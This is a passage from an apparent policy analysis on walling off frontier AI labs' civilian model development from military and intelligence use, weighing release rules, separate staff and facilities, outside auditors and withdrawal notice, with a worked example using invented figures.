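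| Keep training designers off military work | Less help from the best experts | Two teams, and less knowledge of secret uses | Perhaps job records, through an auditor |
| Release models to the public before the military gets them | No early advantage | Harder to hold back a dangerous model | Release dates and the public model's abilities |
| Publish the government's share of computing power | Reveals the scale of secret work | Reveals business information | Whether the figures fit the visible capacity |

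The release rule would have a limited effect on the Pentagon, because Hegseth's 30-day target already counts from a model's public release. It would restrict the NSA more, since the agency may get models before public release under the June 2026 order. The rule would also need an exception for a model as dangerous as Mythos. That exception could give civilian defenders early access while offensive users wait, although the NSA does both defensive and offensive work.

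Keeping training designers out of military work could make the classified copies of a model less safe, and the designers would miss lessons from alignment researchers with security clearances, such as those at OpenAI. A lab could let those researchers report general faults, such as a tendency to invent sources, after a security official removed the secret details. The designers would get slower and vaguer reports, but they would not need clearances.

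A declaration alone would not convince a suspicious government, because a state planning a superintelligence bid could make the same promise. Separate buildings and published figures are more persuasive because they cost money and would make a bid harder to hide. Separate buildings would also let foreign inspectors visit the main training site without seeing military secrets. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could also check the boundary. Beijing might not trust an American auditor but might accept one from a country both governments trust.

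The earlier example, which uses invented figures, shows roughly what a boundary could achieve. If a boundary reduced the share of non-bid projects that were secret from 60 to 20 per cent, 1,000 projects would still include 90 secret bids but only 180 other secret projects. The chance that a secret project was a bid would rise from about 14 to 33 per cent. A rival that attacked whenever that chance exceeded 10 per cent would still attack every secret project, but 180 of its targets would be innocent instead of 540.

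A war or sudden breakthrough would put heavy pressure on any boundary. The Pentagon would want the lab's best engineers at once, and the president could probably override the agreement. The two sides could require public notice before either suspended it, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice from a country that wants to leave. Three months would be a long wait for a military command that needed a better model during a war, and it would give a rival plenty of time to decide how to respond.
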